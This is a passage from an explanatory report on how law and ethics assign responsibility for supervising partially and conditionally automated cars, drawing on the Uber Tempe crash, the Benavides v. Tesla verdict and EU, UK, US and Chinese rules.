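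All EU countries sit on that committee, which held two meetings without a vote and then postponed a third from 1 to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would cancel the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already given, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

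France, which had been one of the most vocal doubters, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. By then Tesla had tightened the driver monitoring and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. It had also reduced how far above the speed limit drivers can set the car, from 50% to 10%. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission still wanted further safety changes before any EU-wide approval.

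Whatever the committee decides, the driver will still have the duty to watch, in every country and at every moment. A yes vote would make that duty harder to perform, since the car would do more of the driving and the driver would use their hands less. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at the British vehicle assessor Thatcham Research, told WardsAuto that "coming back into the loop after long periods of reduced engagement is difficult", but that the driver is still legally responsible.

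### The United States: reports after the crash

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, checks them only once they are on the road. NHTSA has no performance standard for Level 2 automation, so no federal rule sets how soon a car must warn a driver who looks away. State traffic law treats the person behind the wheel as the driver.

The main federal instrument, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01, requires manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve automation. These reports can reveal a pattern only after people have crashed, and a manufacturer cannot report a crash it has not heard about. After investigating the two Ford crashes, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA in April 2026 to require Level 2 cars to notify their makers of reportable crashes automatically. It also wants the cars to record when the automation was available, what alerts it gave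 and which faults it had.

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot require them. In 2017 it asked for better crash data, and it has since closed three of those requests as having met with "unacceptable action". It now also wants the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds based on what each system can handle.

Congress could also act. In *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, Popa (2026) reports that a congressman demanded that NHTSA establish whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The Stay in Your Lane Act, introduced in 2025 with Senator Markey as a sponsor, would require manufacturers to define the conditions in which their automated systems can operate safely and confine the systems to those conditions. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in 2026, would require developers of automated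 driving systems to document their case that their vehicles are safe. It mainly covers vehicles that drive themselves, so it would do little for someone supervising a Level 2 car.

States have gone further for driverless vehicles, mostly by deciding who takes the driver's place. Since 2017, Texas has treated the owner of an automated driving system as the operator under traffic law, whether or not the owner is in the vehicle. In California, police could not write a ticket when nobody was driving. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets them send the manufacturer a notice of the violation instead. Neither approach requires a particular person to watch the vehicle.

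### China: a standard for Level 2 and permits for Level 3

In April 2025, a few weeks after the fatal Xiaomi crash, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their driver assistance could do. That September it published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems that would require cars to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. It would take effect on 1 January 2027. Like Regulation 171, the draft leaves the driver responsible but requires the manufacturer to check on them.

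For Level 3, China has relied on permits for particular cars on particular roads. The ministry granted the first two in December 2025, one for a Changan model in traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and the other for an Arcfox model on certain Beijing expressways at up to 80 km/h. Designated companies were to operate these cars, and private buyers could not use the function. This limits the risk of an unprepared driver, because a company can choose and train its drivers, but the trials will provide less evidence about how ordinary owners respond to takeover requests.

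### Supervisors outside the vehicle

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021 if each has a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres from a distance. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. When the vehicle reports that it cannot continue, the supervisor must assess the manoeuvre it proposes and approve it if it is safe. If the vehicle stops in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay and take any steps needed for safety.

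This division resembles Waymo's remote assistance, but German law puts the duty on an identifiable person. The vehicle must also refuse an instruction that would endanger people. This safeguard works only if the software can detect the danger itself, as the Austin school bus case showed.

In the UK, a company takes on the equivalent duty. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that every authorised vehicle must have a "self-driving entity" responsible for how it drives, and that a vehicle with nobody in charge on board must also have a licensed operator to oversee it. Using a vehicle with neither a person in a position to control it nor licensed oversight will be a crime. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills somebody.

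Mobile robots in the EU will have a comparable rule from 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive. A machine that moves autonomously will need a supervisory function that alerts a remote person to dangerous situations, and it must not operate when that function is off. The supervisor may use the function to stop the machine, restart it or send it to a safe position, but not to do the machine's work. This fits the evidence on remote operators fairly well, because stopping a robot takes less understanding of the scene than steering it. The rule does not limit how many machines one person may supervise, so a company could comply and still have the queues that Waymo had in San Francisco.

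A robot arm bolted to a bench needs no remote supervisor because it does not move around. But if its behaviour is learned, its control system must keep it within its defined task and space, and a person must be able to correct it at any time.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is broader. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Bainbridge would probably have approved of the aim, but the article contains no timings or tests, and Victor's experiments suggest that awareness of a bias does not remove it.

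Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars, because vehicles already have their own approval laws and legislators did not want manufacturers to go through two systems. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. For now, carmakers design their driver monitoring to satisfy Regulation 171.

The AI Act as adopted in 2024 covers machinery directly, including robots in which AI performs a safety function. Its duties for such products were due to begin in August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028. As of December 2026, Article 14 therefore does not yet bind the makers of these robots.

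### Level 3: when the duty comes back

At Level 3 the person may look away, so the law has to specify when they become responsible again. Since 2017, German law has allowed drivers to turn their attention from the road while an approved system is driving, provided they remain receptive enough to take over. They must take over without delay if the system requests it, or if they notice, or it should be obvious to them, that the system can no longer work as intended.

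The second condition makes the driver's duty less clear. A burst tyre is obvious to anyone in the car, but a driver who is reading might not notice heavy rain or a police officer waving traffic to the side. A court would decide afterwards whether the driver should have looked up.

In the UK, Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it because an authorised self-driving feature is on. The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. They still count as the driver for other purposes, so this protection does not cover being drunk or having no licence.

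The immunity has a time limit. When the car needs a person, it issues a "transition demand". In *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), the road safety body PACTS defines this as a timed demand to assume control. Whether the person is still immune then depends on when the offence happens.

| When the offence happens | Is the person immune? |
|---|---|
| Before the demand | Yes |
| After the demand, with time left and the car still driving | Yes |
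| After the person has taken over in time | Only if the car caused the problem earlier and the person has since driven carefully and competently |
| After the time has run out | No, unless the car broke the rules on what it must do when nobody takes over |

Unlike in Germany, the person does not have to notice anything before the demand to take over. The immunity was not in force when the Act passed, according to the official notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The UK government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

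In June 2026 a UN vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The two texts have the same technical requirements. Countries can write one into their own law. The other, Regulation 185, would let a vehicle approved in one participating country be sold in the others, but it is not in force yet. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and more than a fifth of them would have to object to block it.

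*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, says the rules require a "fallback user" for some features but not others. If a feature needs one, the system must check that the user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state. The drafting group has not finished its work, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a request to extend the group's mandate by three years.

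### Whether a clear line is a fair one

The case for a sharp line is that people cannot use a Level 3 car as intended without one. Someone who could be prosecuted when the car runs a red light would have to watch every light, which is a Level 2 driver's job. The immunity also gives the company responsible for the driving a stronger reason to make sure the car drives well, since it can't blame the person in the seat.

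Critics reply that a short transition demand makes people liable again before they are ready to drive. In the illustrative distribution used earlier, about 2% of people holding a phone would respond too late even with the ten seconds that UN Regulation 157 normally allows. Others would have their hands on the wheel by then but would not yet understand the traffic. Under the British rule, both groups lose their immunity when the time runs out.

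Under the Act, losing the immunity does not make anyone guilty, because a prosecutor still has to show that the person committed an offence. The law also does not treat the person as having caused something that only the car did. Somebody who takes over early, in a situation that is already bad, has to meet the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances", and a court could count the few seconds they had as part of those circumstances. A person who doesn't respond can keep the immunity if the car fails to deal properly with their lack of response.

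But to use the immunity, the person must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the time had not run out. The margin may be a second or two, and the proof is likely to be in data the car recorded. In the American crashes described earlier, Tesla withheld basic details from the public. A driver who needed the car's data to prove their case would depend on a company whose interests may be opposed to theirs. The UN rules require automated vehicles to store data about safety-related events, which should help if drivers and courts can obtain it.

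A timer and a readiness check can also conflict. Under the UN rules, the car may not hand over to someone who is not ready, whereas the British immunity ends when the time is up, whether or not the 
person is ready. A legislator could reconcile the two by letting the time run out only once the car has confirmed that the person is looking at the road with their hands free. But a driver could then stay immune by ignoring the request. That may be acceptable if the car can stop safely by itself, but much less so if it would stop in a fast lane.

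The critics' objection is stronger for Level 2, where the law allows no transition period. If the car fails to detect a stationary vehicle, the driver is responsible immediately, even if the car issued no takeover request and had driven for an hour without a mistake.

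## Who is held responsible when the perception model errs

A law can specify who must watch the road without settling who should be punished, or pay, after a death. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 mph when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road ahead. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit and killed her. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to catch the software's mistakes. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the software, the employee and the company each did.

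### What the software made of the pedestrian

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
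| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions. The woman was crossing the road the whole time, but the software kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane. It also had no built-in assumption that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the crossing from her movement if it had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian, but it never recognised her as one.

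The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber called this "action suppression". It applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking that was harder than 7 metres per second squared or that built up very suddenly. Uber had added the pause because false alarms might otherwise have made the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to confirm the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when it began. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after the pause, the car used it. If not, the car sounded an alert and slowed down gently. Its designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

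When the pause began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. By a rough calculation, it needed about 27 metres to stop at Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. Police tests found that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in roughly 21 metres, ignoring the moment brakes take to reach full force. The collision was certain under Uber's limits, but full braking would have prevented it or made it far less severe.

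The car, a Volvo, came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. That braking system was off whenever Uber's software controlled the car, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path with its braking system on, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

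### What the operator and the company did

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no sign of this. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond in time.

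Uber's decisions had left the operator as almost the only safeguard. Its test cars used to carry two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes. About five months before the crash, Uber removed the second person so it could run more cars. A new tablet made note-taking simpler, but the remaining operator now had to look away from the road to do it.

Cameras filmed Uber's operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. Reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, so Uber knew this happened. The division that ran the tests had more than 1,000 staff but no safety manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

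The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's lax oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. These findings have no legal force, and federal law bars the use of the agency's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

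Only the operator faced criminal charges. Uber reached a private settlement with members of the woman's family within two weeks, and in March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

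### A gap in responsibility

Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The Responsibility Gap* that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. People are ordinarily responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do. When a machine's behaviour comes from learning, its maker cannot fully predict it and its operator cannot fully control it, so blaming either would be unjust.

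The Tempe crash does not fit this argument well. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of wrong labels, but people at Uber chose the rules that made the labels so dangerous. They decided that a new label would erase an object's history, that the software would not account for pedestrians crossing mid-block, and that braking would be delayed by a second. Jaywalkers were also a familiar danger. Uber trained its operators to look out for them, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

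Matthias's argument is stronger when a single network maps images to steering, because there may be no separate rule that someone got wrong. Even then, a company knows that the network will make some errors, and it decides where to use the network and how to catch those errors. A fireworks maker cannot tell which rocket will misfire, but still has to test a sample and print a safe distance on the box. A company can therefore be blamed for poor safeguards, which answers much of Matthias's argument but not all of it. A company that took every reasonable precaution could still release a car that kills somebody. There might then be nobody to blame, and the question would be who should compensate the family.

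### A person who absorbs the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) raises nearly the opposite worry in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France 447, where public accounts focused on the pilots' errors.

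Elish's idea explains who escaped punishment in the Tempe case better than it excuses the person in the driver's seat, who was the only one convicted. She could not change the braking rules or bring back the second operator, but she controlled whether a television show was playing on her phone, and she probably could have stopped the car if she had been watching the road. The idea applies more fully to the drivers in Victor's experiments who hit an obstacle they were looking at, because the automation had made that failure much more likely.

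### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what it would take for people to be genuinely in control of such a machine. A hand near the wheel is not enough. They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
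- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The Uber car failed the tracking condition. Everybody involved had a strong reason not to hit a person, wherever that person was crossing, but the car's behaviour did not reflect it. Its pause before braking instead reflected a reason to avoid violent stops after false alarms. That reason was legitimate, but it should have counted for much less once a collision was imminent.

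The tracing condition is harder to judge. The operator had completed three weeks of training, had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and knew her job was to intervene, so she met at least part of the condition. But Uber relied on her to do something people do badly, and nobody at the company was specifically assigned to ask whether one person could do it for hours. Some engineers knew about the pause, some managers knew operators used their phones, and others had removed the second operator. If no single person understood how these decisions combined, the condition was met only weakly.

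This account is more useful before a crash than after one. A company that applied it in 2017 would have had to name somebody who understood the whole arrangement and would answer for it. A court could not use the two conditions to divide damages, because they provide no measure of how much blame each person deserves and no threshold for how well a system must track people's reasons.

### The operator's duty

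One reply to this sympathy for operators is that a trained operator accepts a duty. Uber paid its operator to watch the road, and she knew the company forbade phones. A lifeguard who watches television while somebody drowns is at fault, even if the job is dull and the pool is badly run. Sven Nyholm argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that people and automated cars act together, with people supervising, so responsibility falls on the people who direct and oversee the machine. That can include both the operator and the company. Finding the operator guilty does not make Uber any less responsible, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them.

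This reply is right about the phone. It would be much weaker if the operator had been facing the road and her attention had drifted after 19 uneventful minutes, because a duty that most people cannot perform is a poor basis for punishment. The NTSB somewhat blurs the difference between drifting attention and chosen distraction when it calls her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She chose to stream a show, even if complacency may explain why doing so had come to feel safe.

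The argument also applies poorly to people who buy a Level 2 car. They aren't given a three-week course or paid a wage, and the carmaker may have told them how capable the car is.

### How outsiders assign blame

In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars when Both Make Mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) tested whether people blame machines less than human drivers. They described hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian and asked people how to allocate the blame. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver that could override the primary one. Either could be a person or a machine.

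In some stories, only the secondary driver made a mistake, by steering into a pedestrian when the primary driver was on a safe course. In others, both made mistakes, because the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people put less blame on the machine.

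In the Tempe crash and most Level 2 crashes, the car misses a hazard and the person misses the car's error. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automation in such cases, and suggested that governments should set safety standards rather than let verdicts determine them.

Later experiments support part of this. Beckers and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid*, found that people mainly blamed the driver even when they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, which is close to what Elish describes. But Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations*, found that people blamed automated vehicles more than they blamed human drivers. So people do not seem to be generally lenient towards machines, and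 may be lenient only when there is also a careless human to blame.

These participants read short stories in which the facts were certain. They did not meet a grieving family, or spend weeks hearing evidence from two sides who dispute the facts, as a jury does.

### How courts divide fault

A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant is guilty, and the driver is usually the easiest to prosecute. Alcohol, speed and phone use are familiar to prosecutors and fairly simple to prove, while a design decision may involve dozens of people. In September 2024, prosecutors charged the driver in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash with offences including homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence. In California, a Tesla driver received probation in 2023 after his car ran a red light on Autopilot and killed two people.

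The NTSB listed Ford's failure to integrate its speed control properly with BlueCruise as a contributing factor in the Philadelphia crash. That finding does little for the driver in criminal court, because the law does not excuse drunk driving on the ground that the car should have prevented the crash.

A civil court can divide fault by percentage, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the main example so far. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Travelling at more than 60 mph, the car ran a stop sign and a red light at a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, the system had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians. The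 main failure was therefore in how the car responded to those detections.

Tesla argued that McGee was solely at fault, partly because he had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had done too little to keep drivers attentive and should not have let Autopilot run on a road it was not designed for. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%.

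| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensation | About $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | About $43 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total Tesla has to pay | About $243 million |

快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have backed Tesla's appeal. They want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which they say is the maximum under Florida law. The limit would be about $128 million if the court multiplies only Tesla's share of the compensation, which would cut the punitive award by more than a third, but about $387 million if it multiplies the total, which would leave the award intact.

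In February 2026, the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla's appeal was still pending in August. In a brief described in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), business groups argue that the verdict would wrongly require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's lawyer points out in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury found the driver mainly responsible.

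Punitive damages punish a company's own conduct, so a minority share of the fault does not by itself rule them out. A more serious objection is that if the whole industry lets drivers use Level 2 systems on unsuitable roads, a jury that punishes one company for it is in effect writing a safety standard, without the testing and consultation that a regulator would carry out. However, the jury had no federal performance standard to apply instead.

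The 67% share of the blame assigned to McGee fits what Awad and colleagues found, though the $200 million penalty hardly suggests leniency towards the company. One verdict cannot show whether juries are too lenient towards automation, and few more may follow soon because Tesla has settled other cases before trial. *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* (Chen, 2026) reports a settlement over a 2023 death in Arizona, apparently from the fatal crash in NHTSA's investigation of crashes in poor visibility.

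In September 2026, Tesla also settled a case about a Model S that hit a fire engine in California in 2023 while on Autopilot, killing the car's driver. IT之家 reports that the judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and had let a fraudulent misrepresentation claim go ahead. A trial would have tested how far a carmaker's promises shift responsibility away from a driver who believed them. The settlement is confidential, so other courts and drivers learn little from it.

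### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is due to apply from 9 December 2026. It covers products that companies put on the market after that date, so cars already on sale stay under the 1985 rules. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but they do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

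The directive treats software, including AI models, as a product. A supplier of a faulty perception model can therefore be liable as well as the carmaker. A manufacturer also generally remains responsible for defects that arise after the sale from its own updates, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. To decide whether a product is defective, a court considers how the maker presented it, how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and the effect of any ability to keep learning. So the defence that the driver should have been watching may be weaker if the company could foresee that many drivers would not be.

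An injured cyclist could find it impossible to prove that a neural network was defective, so the directive tries to help claimants in two ways. First, if a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective. Second, a court must presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

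The directive would also divide damages differently than the Florida court did. If a defective car and a careless driver both contribute to a bystander's injury, the driver's share of the fault does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The manufacturer can then try to recover part of the money from the driver. Given the same facts and compensation as in *Benavides*, Tesla would have owed the victims the full $129 million, though the directive itself provides no punitive damages. If the injured person is the careless driver, a court can reduce or refuse compensation.

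These rules make it easier to get compensation, but they do not decide who deserves blame. The European Commission also proposed a directive on fault in cases involving AI, but dropped it in 2025.

### Why responsibility depends on records

The second-by-second table for the Tempe crash was possible because the test car carried extensive recording equipment and Uber handed over the data. Crashes of consumer cars can leave far less data, as the two BlueCruise crashes of 2024 showed.

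| Crash | What the car recorded |
|---|---|
| Tempe | Object labels, predicted paths, planned actions and video for the whole trip |
| San Antonio | Nothing in the main BlueCruise module, but five seconds of gaze data in another |
| Philadelphia | Two seconds before the crash in the main module, with very low-resolution images of the road |

Ford suggested that the San Antonio car had lost power before it could save the data, but police footage showed its hazard lights flashing after the crash. The NTSB never found out why the module had failed. The car also sent a separate stream of driving data to Ford, which stopped five and a half minutes before the impact. In Philadelphia, two seconds of data were not enough to show how the car ahead had moved before it swerved, or whether it had blocked the Ford's sensors from detecting the stopped vehicles.

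Investigators needed Ford's help to read the data, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier. The NTSB says that without this help, neither it nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when investigators called.

A company's control of the data can also affect a trial. In August 2025, The Washington Post reported that Tesla had told the *Benavides* plaintiffs for years that it did not have key data from the crash. The plaintiffs' expert then recovered the data from the car's computer. The car had sent Tesla a copy shortly after the crash. Tesla denied acting improperly and said it had made a mistake. Either way, the jury might never have learned what the car had detected if the computer had been destroyed or the plaintiffs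 had been unable to afford an expert.

The public sees even less. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes more deaths that came to light through redacted federal records. As in the Florida and Arizona cases described earlier, redactions can keep outsiders from knowing whether the software, the driver or somebody else made the decisive mistake.

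Companies have some good reasons to keep this data secret. Detailed logs can reveal how their software works, and video from a car shows people who never agreed to be filmed. A court can protect trade secrets and privacy while still letting the injured person's experts see the evidence, which is roughly what the European directive provides for. But a maker whose cars record very little has little to hand over, and the presumption that follows a refusal to disclose may not apply to data that never existed.

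European law covers part of this problem separately. Since July 2024, all new passenger cars in the EU have had to carry a recorder that stores the state of their safety systems before a crash. According to the NTSB, the recording covers 30 seconds. American rules do not require a recorder, although nearly all new cars have one. In 2024, NHTSA lengthened the period that such recorders must cover from 5 to 20 seconds, but it did not require them to record automation data. The agency had planned to consider adding that requirement but abandoned the plan in 2025.

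The NTSB recommends automatic crash reports to the maker and recorders that store the automation's status, alerts and faults. The recorders would show whether a person or the automation was driving.

That list is too short for errors of perception. A model that fails to recognise a pedestrian may be working as designed, so the car would have no fault to record. Investigators also need a record of the objects the software detected, the labels it gave them and the paths it predicted. A recorder limited to the recommended list would have shown that the automation in the Tempe car was on and that it sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, but not that the software had labelled a woman on foot as a vehicle and then as a bicycle.
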